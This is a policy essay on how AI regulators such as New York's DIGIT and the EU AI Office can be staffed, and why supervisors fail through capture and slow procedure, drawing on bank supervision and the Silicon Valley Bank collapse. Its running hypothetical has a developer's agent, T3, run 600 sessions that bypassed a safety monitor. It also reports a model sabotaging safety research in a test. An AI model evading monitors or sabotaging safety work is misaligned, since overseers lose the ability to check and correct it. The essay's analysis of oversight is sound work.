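New York is starting almost from nothing. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director of the state's AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). He was its first full-time hire, a little over three months before the RAISE Act took effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. From January the office must register developers, receive incident reports and quarterly risk filings, write an annual report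 on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act. EconoTimes reported that the attorney general's separate enforcement unit had chosen a leader by mid-November and was still hiring.

California's SB 53 sends the confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, instead of creating an AI office. The law charges developers no fee to pay for staff to read the summaries.

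The European Union has many more people, although the published numbers are hard to reconcile. In a 2026 parliamentary reply, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit had a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36 in late July. Three days later, McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). At the end of September, the New York Times still counted about 40 in the safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new staff may not have arrived yet, or they may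 work in other parts of the office.

Forty people would be more than enough for the examinations in the screening example. But the EU's safety unit has a much wider job, because it deals with every provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk and can run its own evaluations. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article, limits on staff and budget have hampered enforcement. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030. That would be about enough for dedicated teams of 16 at ten developers. Until then, AI Founders expects the EU to enforce the rules selectively and mostly in response to complaints.

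The British AI Security Institute is the best-resourced of the AI bodies, but it is not a regulator. Around the start of 2025 it had more than 150 staff, according to an article by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who was asking for over 200 at the EU's office. The institute can test models only if companies agree, and in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. The EU's office has the powers the institute lacks, but far fewer staff.

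The American federal centre has a small budget and has struggled to keep a director. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British budget around $80 million. At an assumed $250,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now also acts as its director.

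In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill might make the centre more stable, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

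Bank supervision operates on a different scale. Tarullo estimates that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew from 2,448 in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022, but the banks grew faster. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation, and their business became more complicated. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters, about 500 people, by 30%. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the system as a whole would lose a much smaller share.

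### What happens when supervisors have less time

More examiners are worth paying for only if they change what companies do. The clearest evidence comes from an office move that happened to reduce examinations. In 1983, the government office that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly financed house purchases) in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff chose not to go, and examinations fell sharply for a couple of years. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared lenders in those five states with lenders elsewhere. The lenders with fewer examinations took more risk and grew faster, and their failures eventually cost more.

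The lenders did not cause the move, so it is much like an experiment. The obvious rival explanation is the 1986 collapse in oil prices, which badly damaged the economies of Texas and Louisiana. The collapse can explain some of the losses, but it cannot easily explain why lenders took bigger risks in the two years before it.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts gives extra hours to its largest banks, so a bank that ranks third in a district of small banks can get more attention than a very similar bank that ranks fifteenth in New York. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

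That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Correia and colleagues that strictly supervised banks lent less in 2008. But Hirtle and colleagues counted hours of supervision, while Correia and colleagues compared stricter agencies with more lenient ones during a crisis. Extra hours may let supervisors find the real problems and leave the rest of the bank alone. Managers of a district's leading bank might also be more careful for reasons unrelated to supervision, although Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on size, complexity and risk.

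A regulator with a fixed staff can give one company more attention only by giving another less. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used Federal Reserve supervisors' recorded hours to model how supervisors divide their time. They estimated that more hours reduce a bank's risk and that large banks need fewer hours for their size than small ones. After 2008, supervisors moved hours towards the largest banks. In the model, this increased average risk across banks, but it may still have been right because the failure of a giant bank does far more damage. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what supervisors were trying to achieve, so they are weaker evidence than the move to Dallas.

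A regulator's capacity depends on its staff's expertise as well as their number. When Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC, in its own review, blamed difficulty in filling the team assigned to the bank and, according to Tarullo, the team's lack of experience for a bank changing so fast. The supervisory team at Silicon Valley Bank also lacked expertise while the bank was growing rapidly, and AI developers change faster than either bank did.

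All three studies compare supervisors who had some time with supervisors who had more. New York and California are much closer to having none, and the first few examiners presumably achieve more than the next few hundred. But nobody has measured this for AI, and inexperienced examiners without an agreed measure of safety might achieve less than the banking results suggest.

### Stretching a small staff

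New York covers the cost by charging large developers. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, an office of 25 would cost $6.25 million, or $625,000 for each of ten developers. A company must have more than $500 million in revenue to count as large, so even the smallest would pay only about 0.125% of its revenue.

The American bank agencies also fund themselves. Tarullo thinks this helps protect them from political pressure because Congress does not set their budgets each year. But the Federal Reserve's own leaders still cut its supervision staff. Fees also don't ensure that a regulator can fill the posts they fund. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had trouble recruiting and was losing some people to its British counterpart. In November 2025 the office was planning to hire 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over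 50 staff to support centralized operations*. A fee law should therefore set the number of examiners the regulator must employ, because otherwise the money may accumulate while posts stay empty.

Borrowing staff from another organisation, known as secondment, is quicker than recruiting. Pisonero Hernández notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency already supports the department that contains the AI Office. New York's office could borrow bank examiners from elsewhere in its own department. They would not know much about AI, but they could interview engineers and trace figures to their source.

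The people who know most about frontier models work for the developers, but lending them to the regulator creates conflicts of interest that are hard to resolve. An engineer on loan from a developer could not fairly examine her own employer. If she examined a rival instead, she would learn its secrets and then return to her job. Universities and non-profit evaluators are better sources of secondees, but they have few people to spare. Secondees also leave after a year or two, perhaps just as they have learned how one company's systems work.

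Private auditors could take over much of the checking. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that joined and met the required standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

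When auditors compete for customers, some may do so by being lenient. Ball calls this a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but any safeguard needs officials who can tell a lenient auditor from an efficient one. The most reliable way to tell them apart is to repeat some of their audits. If the regulator repeated two of ten audits a year as narrow examinations, it would need 36 person-weeks, which is less than one full-time post. Repeating audits would also require access to the auditors' unredacted work, which Illinois does not clearly give its officials. The two or three officials who did this work would have to be at least as good as the auditors, and would be hard to keep because audit firms can probably offer them better jobs.

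#### AI that reads the record

Tarullo doubts that the agencies could ever hire enough excellent supervisors to give thousands of banks the attention that the largest ones receive. He proposes that an agency build its own AI model and feed it financial data, confidential supervisory records and the banks' communications. The model would look for anomalies and weaknesses. Supervisors would investigate each one and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Tarullo admits that the idea has "a certain deus ex machina feel", and at first the model would only supplement ordinary examinations.

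AI models are now good enough to do at least the reading. At half an hour each, Tarn's 1,500 honeypot transcripts would take one person 750 hours to read. If a model read them all and flagged 5%, and examiners read those 75 plus another 60 chosen at random, the examiners' reading would take 67.5 hours.

The saving on a whole examination is smaller, because much of the work isn't reading. Hsu mentions repeated requests to the bank and extensive drafting and redrafting, and people still have to conduct the interviews. If reading takes 40% of an examination and software removes nine-tenths of it, the examination takes about 58 person-weeks instead of 90. The regulator in the main example would then need 11 examiners instead of 17. Software that also drafted reports and reran tests could save more.

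Unlike banks, AI developers might build the software used to examine them. If officials used T3 to read Tarn's records, they would be relying on the system under suspicion. METR's free use of Anthropic's models shows how easily this dependence can arise. A rival's model would be better, but models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems, and the rival should not see Tarn's files. The safest choice is probably an open-weight model run on the regulator's own computers, even if it is some months behind the best.

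Officials can also test the reading software by hiding 20 doctored transcripts, each containing an act of sabotage, among the real ones. If the software finds all 20, officials can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 14% of such cases. The test doesn't measure how well the software catches kinds of sabotage that officials did not think of, so people should keep reading a random sample of transcripts.

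A regulator also needs staff to act on what its software finds. Tarullo reports that a model in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank before the bank failed, and that nobody followed up. A regulator that buys better software without hiring anyone may just get more warnings that it doesn't act on.

### The first year with three people

Three people supply 132 person-weeks a year. If one person spends a week on each of the 40 summaries, that leaves 92. Three narrow examinations take another 54. The remaining 38 have to cover incident reports, legal work and everything else, so the office has little time to spare.

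The regulator's first task should be to make sure the records will still exist when it has time to examine them. It should require developers to keep the tests and logs behind each summary and to file an index of them. This requires almost nothing from the regulator, and hiring more staff later cannot make up for deleted logs. If the law does not let the regulator require this, it should ask the legislature for that power straight away. DIGIT has to recommend changes to the RAISE Act in any case.

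Next, it should keep a list of every document and field that each developer must submit, and follow up on anything missing within five working days. One person can do this in a few hours a week. The OCC's much larger team at JPMorgan did not do this before the London Whale losses.

The office should then ask every developer one factual question, such as how many sessions of internal agents the company's job scheduler recorded last month and how many its monitor logged. The company should explain any large gap between the two numbers. Written questions suit a small office because the letter takes a day to write and the company does most of the work. The EU's office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests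 were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them harder to answer than that suggests.

The office should spend two of its three examinations on the filings that look worst and the third on one picked at random. It should not build its own laboratory for testing models, because other organisations already test them better and a single serious evaluation could take up the whole year.

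The three people should probably be a lawyer, an engineer who can search logs, and someone with professional experience examining banks or nuclear plants. DIGIT already has its lawyer, so it should hire the engineer next. Hsu warns that specialists tend to make an agency's priorities hard to change. In an office this small, all three will also have to read summaries and sit in on interviews.

Finally, the office should publish how many filings it read, how many triggers it did not follow up and how many examinations it postponed for lack of staff. Companies would learn that the chance of an examination is low, which is a real drawback, but they can already infer that from the office's staff of three. Legislators, who decide whether the office gets a fourth employee, are less likely to have noticed the shortage.

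## Capture and other reasons regulators fail to act

A regulator can have enough examiners and still fail to act on what they find. A dedicated Federal Reserve team supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) for most of the two years before the bank failed on 10 March 2023, and the team found many problems.

The bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. By the end of 2022 about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose during 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw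 another $100 billion the day after.

### Sixteen months at Silicon Valley Bank

Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve published an unusually frank review of its own work. The dates below come from the review's *Executive Summary* and its chapter on supervision.

| Date | What supervisors did or learned |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | They issued six findings on how SVB managed liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand. They considered rating its governance "deficient" but decided they needed more evidence. |
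| May 2022 | They issued three findings on the board, internal audit and risk management. |
| July 2022 | A stricter liquidity rule began to apply to SVB, which failed its own stress test. Supervisors took no action. |
| August 2022 | They downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and began planning a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix problems. |
| November 2022 | They issued a finding that SVB's interest-rate models were unreliable and planned another downgrade. |
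| December 2022 | The team warned senior officials in a memo that SVB might have to sell bonds at a loss to repay depositors. |
| February 2023 | Staff named SVB in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board as having "significant safety and soundness risks". |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB failed. The memorandum was still a draft and the second downgrade was not final. |

The first downgrade took more than nine months from the liquidity findings. The memorandum took over seven months and never reached the bank.

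The oldest of the 31 open findings dated from June 2019. Thirteen concerned information technology and data security, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. In 2020 and 2021, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed that risk, but had raised them only as advice. An official who counted the findings would have known that SVB was badly run, but would have had trouble identifying interest-rate risk as the problem that was about to destroy it.

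Staff shortages explain some of the early neglect. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank was growing rapidly. But the Federal Reserve then enlarged the team from about eight posts to 20, and had filled 15 of them by December 2022. The larger team found the problems but still took too long to act on them.

### Procedure, standards and signals from above

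Much of the delay was procedural. In autumn 2021 the new team wanted to rate SVB's governance as deficient, but the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Officials postponed the ratings to include another examination. The memorandum then needed review by the San Francisco Fed, two divisions of the Board in Washington and the state regulator. Officials delayed it again while they considered whether forthcoming examinations might add to it. Because examinations recur, waiting for the next one can postpone action indefinitely.

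The lack of a clear standard made this worse. Tarullo points out that Congress has never said how safe supervision should make banks. SVB's reported capital was well above the minimum, because the rules let it leave out most of the fall in its bonds' value. Examiners who thought the bank unsafe therefore had to persuade their colleagues on judgement alone. But the lack of a standard can't explain the failure to act in July 2022, when SVB broke a regulation by holding too little cash and easily sold assets. According to the Federal Reserve's review, that should have led to an order to fix the shortfall at once.

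Staff also believed that their leaders did not want them to act. They told the reviewers about pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required either. In 2021 they warned SVB to expect a memorandum about information technology, then dropped it without being ordered to, because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

Commentators disagree about how much weight to give these signals. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth, that the handover between teams went badly and that examiners should have looked harder at interest rates. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this report is more critical of the examiners and does not blame a less assertive culture under Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision. Tarullo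 reads the same report as evidence that leaders had made formal action harder to start.

The argument has since become political. In March 2026 the current head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced an outside review (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the first review was rushed and limited in scope. In June a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objected that the contractor, Starling Trust Sciences, appeared to have close ties to Quarles. In July another Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter asked the inspector general to look into the new review. An AI regulator should settle who will investigate its failures before any occur, because afterwards everyone who could choose the investigator may have an interest in the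 findings.

The Federal Reserve's review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors. This makes bribery unlikely, but capture can take subtler forms. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed its liquidity test, it called the shortfall "operational", and supervisors did the same. According to the inspector general, they also seemed to share the bank's belief that loyal depositors would stay. When SVB's models gave unwelcome results, the bank changed the assumptions instead of reducing the risk, and supervisors did not respond forcefully. In each case, supervisors relied on the bank's account although they had the power to check it.

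So capture was probably a smaller cause than slow procedure and weak support from above, and it mostly meant that supervisors accepted explanations too easily. Both conclusions are uncertain. Tarullo cautions that reviews written after a failure make hard decisions look obvious, and that these reviews contain little about what supervisors said to each other. For example, an examiner may have objected to the word "operational" and lost the argument.

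### Why Tarullo expects supervision to keep failing

Tarullo argues that bank supervision is prone to serious failures like the one at SVB, even under leaders who want it to be strict, partly because almost nobody demands strictness in good times. Borrowers want loans, and insured depositors have little to fear. When the bank agencies proposed guidance in January 2006 to restrain lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many with large losses on such loans.

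Excessive strictness is also easier to see than excessive leniency. A bank knows when an examiner has asked too much of it, and it can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress. When an examiner asks too little, often nobody knows until the bank fails. Officials therefore hear many more complaints about strictness than about leniency, whichever mistake is more common.

Career incentives also discourage examiners from pursuing unusual risks. Leaders cannot watch every examiner, so they set priorities, which accumulate into a checklist. An examiner who completes the list has done what her superiors wanted. If she leaves part of it undone to pursue an unusual risk, she may have to explain herself, and she may be wrong about the risk. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why the fear of a later investigation does not outweigh these incentives. They told him that any one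 bank will probably not fail, while displeasing one's superiors has immediate consequences.

All of this would apply to Tarn's examiners, and they would get even less feedback. Missed sabotage may never be discovered, so a lenient examiner might finish her career with a perfect record. Her checklist would also go out of date within months. If it included the monitor's catch rate, she could check that thoroughly and never compare the monitor's logs with the scheduler's.

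Elected leaders may also gain more direct control over regulators. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. A new federal AI regulator is unlikely to have more protection than the OCC and the FDIC. Its staff would learn what the administration wanted without being told, much as San Francisco's examiners did.

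### Three kinds of capture

Suppose Tarn's examiners discover the 600 sessions that bypassed the monitor but leave them out of their report. An examiner might do this because she hopes to work for Tarn or still owns shares in it, which is capture by material interest. Another might have spent so long among engineers with deadlines that switching off a slow monitor seems normal to her, which is capture by shared outlook. A third, unable to search the scheduler's records herself, might depend on Tarn's explanation and believe that the sessions were harmless test jobs.

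The public is served equally badly in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A ban on job moves wouldn't help the examiner who can't search the records, and training her to do so wouldn't address the first examiner's shares.

Relying on summaries makes regulators more dependent on Tarn, which chooses the words, measures and comparisons. An official who never sees the logs cannot check them. Close access can reduce this dependence, but only if examiners use it to look at records. The OCC had about 65 people at JPMorgan when they misunderstood what the finance chief told them about the London Whale's portfolio.

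Close access increases the risk of a shared outlook, because examiners see Tarn's staff every day and may come to like and admire them. It also gives examiners more chances to impress a future employer. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes deference as a particular danger where companies can pay much more than the government. An official who reads summaries in an office in Albany has less contact with Tarn, but she may still want a job there.

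### Evidence from examiners and their careers

The best comparison of lenient and strict examiners comes from banks that state and federal agencies take turns examining. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed.

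This could be capture, since state officials are closer to local banks. But the researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. The differences were related to how much weight examiners gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. A state official who fears that a strict rating will reduce lending in a struggling town may be mistaken, but she isn't acting for personal gain. An AI office in a state that depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes could feel similar pressure.

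Studies of careers also count against the simplest version of capture, in which examiners earn private jobs by being lenient. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced job moves through the published CVs of bank regulators and found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was intense. If leniency earned them jobs, more should have left when enforcement was weak. The researchers think banks were hiring people who understood the rules causing the banks trouble. Shive and Forster (2017) found that measures of risk at financial firms fell after the firms hired former regulators, which is also easier to explain by expertise than by favours.

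Tarullo adds that a bank has little use for a former supervisor who agreed with everything. That is plausible, but these studies describe averages, and a few influential examiners could still have traded leniency for jobs. An examiner could also act out of self-interest by favouring complicated rules that only people like her understand, which would make her valuable but look like strictness.

Some testimony about shared outlook is more direct. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks and that people were afraid to speak up. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." These were opinions given after a disaster, and Beim had no way to measure how much harm the deference had done. But the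 Federal Reserve's internal reviews of its work before the crisis made similar criticisms, and according to Tarullo, the reports on the 2023 failures largely repeated them.

An examiner's temperament also matters. Beyhaghi and colleagues, who found that tough examiners tend to stay tough, also found that in the year after a rating one grade tougher than public data predicted, banks had about 6% lower assets than otherwise and slightly more equity. In the year after an unexpectedly lenient rating, banks had more bad loans. The results were similar when they allowed for each examiner's usual strictness, so private information seems to matter too. Still, a bank that happens to get a lenient examiner may take more risk even if there is no capture.

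### How far this applies to AI

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early study of capture in AI policy, reports interviews with 17 experts on American policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which questions policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy, nine mentioned control over information and seven mentioned capture through the companies' status. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none. They were discussing policymaking, before any American AI office had supervisory work to do, so the study identifies likely channels of capture but doesn't measure their effect on examiners.

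People move between AI developers and government institutes in both directions. The British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. A few careers can't show whether anybody became more lenient. The British institute has also published results that embarrassed developers, including the test in which Mythos 5 compromised safety research more often than older models.

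The banking studies may be too reassuring about AI regulators. A bank examiner can choose among thousands of employers, while a specialist in frontier models has perhaps half a dozen. Developers also pay staff partly in shares, so a recruit from industry may own a stake worth many years of her government salary. She would then have a financial interest in the company's success even without the prospect of a job there. An AI regulator should require recruits to sell such shares before they examine any developer, which is simpler than preventing their career ambitions from influencing their work.

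Dependence on developers is probably the most serious danger, because examiners have no agreed measure of safety they could use to contradict a developer. When SVB called its shortfall operational, supervisors could cite a regulation to dispute it. Examiners have no such regulation to cite if Tarn says that an alert within a day counts as catching sabotage.

### What the usual remedies would do

Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, lists protections that other industries use, including moving supervisors between firms at least every five years, cooling-off periods before they can join a firm they supervised, horizontal examinations, overlapping agencies and outside review of supervisors' work. Several have been tried in banking, with mixed results.

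Good evidence supports rotating examiners. If strictness depends partly on the examiner, rotation prevents a company from keeping a lenient one forever, and alternating between state and federal agencies has exposed problems that one of them missed. But SVB's change of teams caused months of delay, because the new team had to learn about the bank and was reluctant to contradict the old rating. An AI office should therefore replace one examiner at a time and let the newcomer set aside previous conclusions without having to justify doing so. Five years between rotations is also far too long for AI. Two years might be reasonable, although an office with three examiners would soon run out of people new to the company.

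Moving examiners off-site would reduce daily contact, but the ratings of off-site bank examiners suggest that they learn less. Examiners could instead work at Tarn for three weeks and then write their report elsewhere.

A cooling-off period places little burden on bank examiners. American law bars senior examiners for one year from working for a bank they recently oversaw, but they can join a different bank. In AI, a single horizontal examination could cover every frontier developer, so the same rule would bar an examiner from most of her profession. The evidence that leniency helps examiners get industry jobs is weak, so a long ban might keep out more good recruits than bad ones. A ban of six or twelve months on full pay would be fairer. An examiner should also stop working on a company's file as soon as she begins talking to it about a job.

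Horizontal examinations help most with dependence, because other developers' answers can contradict Tarn's. But they can become a reason to wait. The record on SVB suggests that supervisors held back a stronger message on liquidity in 2022 because a horizontal review was due in 2023. A regulator should use such reviews to find new problems, but it should act on the problems it already knows about without waiting for a review.

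Overlapping agencies help find problems but hinder action when each must approve the response. Suppose two agencies each have an independent 70% chance of recognising a serious problem. The chance that at least one recognises it is 91%, but if both must recognise it before either can act, the chance of action falls to 49%. SVB had a federal and a state supervisor, and its memorandum was going back to the state for another round of review when the bank failed. New York and California should be able to read each other's findings on Tarn, and each should be able to act alone.

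Peer review failed at SVB. Federal Reserve Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of its regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team responsible for SVB. The same staff took part in decisions about the bank, so criticising the San Francisco Fed would have meant criticising themselves. Reviewers should have had no part in the decisions they review. They should also review some files where nothing has gone wrong, because inspectors general mostly study banks that have already failed.

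Better records can also help. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that it could do more to reduce the risk of capture, including by improving how it documents decisions. Without a record of what an examiner first concluded and who changed it, a reviewer can't tell whether the office was captured or careful.

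After the 2023 failures, the GAO also suggested a clear process for escalating concerns, which Tarullo says should include deadlines. With a limit of 60 days for a rating decision and another 60 for a memorandum, SVB would have had a signed one by early March 2022, before interest rates began to rise. The memorandum would have covered liquidity management, so SVB could have complied and still kept its bonds. But the examiners would have had a year to check whether the bank did what it had agreed to do.

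Tarn's safety case lasts 13 weeks, so an AI office would need shorter limits, perhaps ten working days to decide on a serious finding. If officials miss the deadline, the finding should go to the company anyway, with a note that the regulator has not decided how to respond, so that officials can't keep a problem quiet by delaying.

### The complaint that examiners overreach

Banks, by contrast, complain that supervisors are too demanding, and the SVB case gives that complaint some support. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". In his view, tougher supervision would not have helped, because examiners had focused on the wrong things. The list of supervisory findings at SVB, which had 13 entries on technology and one on interest rates, is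 consistent with that view.

Tarullo largely agrees about the problem. Examiners may issue findings on trivial matters to show their superiors that they have worked through the checklist. They may also insist on a "best practice" when the bank's own method works equally well. These habits can lead a supervisor both to burden a bank with unnecessary demands and to miss the risk that causes it to fail.

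Secrecy makes overreach harder to resist. Suppose an examiner tells Tarn in a meeting that she would be "more comfortable" if T3 never ran for more than two hours. She cites no rule and writes nothing down. Tarn could refuse, but she will examine it again next quarter. Tarn's rivals don't know about the request, so they can't object that she treated them differently, and no court will review an informal remark. Wills accepts that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily or obstruct useful innovation. If T3 could safely run for four hours, Tarn would lose work without any gain in safety, and the public would never learn why.

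American bank agencies have responded by narrowing what examiners may pursue. Since 2021 they have stated in their rules that guidance is not legally binding. In June 2025 Bowman said that supervisors should focus more on material financial risks and less on processes and documentation. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a similar limit that October. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for any horizontal examination.

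If these changes had applied to SVB, the focus on financial risk might have eliminated many of the technology findings and left examiners more time to ask about the bank's bonds. But SVB could also have been labelled "well managed" seven months before it collapsed. In August 2022 it had acceptable ratings for capital and liquidity and a deficient one for governance, a combination that can qualify under the Federal Reserve's 2025 standard.

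Copying the limit would do more damage in AI than in banking. A bank examiner who can't criticise a process can still criticise the bank's capital, but AI has no equivalent of capital, which leaves its examiners almost nothing except processes to examine. If they could raise only problems that had caused material harm, or were demonstrably about to, they would have to ignore the 600 unmonitored sessions, which harmed nobody as far as anyone knows.

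There are better ways to restrain examiners. They should put each demand in writing, name the claim in the safety case that it affects and say what evidence would satisfy them. An official outside the team should hear appeals within two weeks, and the disputed fact should stay on the record during the appeal. The regulator should also publish a yearly list of its demands without naming the companies. Tarn could then see whether other companies had received the same demand, and the public could judge whether examiners were asking about the right things.

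Requiring examiners to put their demands in writing would make some useful conversations stiffer. An examiner can often learn more by asking an engineer a casual question than by sending a formal letter. The rule should therefore apply only when an examiner wants the company to change something, leaving her free to ask any question informally.

### Signs that an office is failing

Legislators usually learn that a supervisor was too weak after something has collapsed. They could watch for earlier signs, most of which the supervisor can publish without revealing anything about a company's systems.

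| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings stay open past their deadlines | The company does not expect consequences | The repair is difficult |
| Months pass between a finding and a decision | Too many officials must agree | The evidence is mixed |
| Examinations never lead a company to correct a filed figure | Examiners accept what they are told | The filings are accurate |
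| Leaders reject no proposals for action | Staff propose only what they expect leaders to approve | Staff and leaders agree |
| Most findings concern documents, and few concern the claim that a system is safe | Examiners are working through a checklist | The documents are the real weakness |
| A second team reaches much harsher conclusions from the same records | The first team was lenient or lacked skill | The second team was too severe |
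| Examiners join companies soon after favourable reports on them | Material interest | The company is good, and so are the examiners |
| No company ever appeals | The office demands too little, or companies fear retaliation | Its demands are reasonable |

A lack of rejected proposals may be the easiest sign to misread. After San Francisco's staff dropped the memorandum on technology in 2021, leaders had nothing to reject, and the office would have looked harmonious. A regulator could detect dropped concerns by asking its examiners anonymously each year what they had decided not to raise and why, and an outsider should read the answers.

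Having a second team examine the same records is the most informative check for bias, but also the most expensive. Repeating only two examinations a year can't reveal a modest bias, though it could expose a gross one, such as a team that never looked for sessions the monitor didn't cover. The second team should choose its own sample and should not see the first team's report until it has finished its own examination.

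Offices can game these figures as easily as companies can game theirs. If legislators reward a short list of open findings, examiners will close findings early or stop issuing them. The office should report how many findings it opened, how many it closed, and how many of those closed involved problems that a later check found had not been fixed. Three unfixed problems in a sample of ten closed findings would be a bad result, but an office that had checked none would not know whether its work had changed anything.
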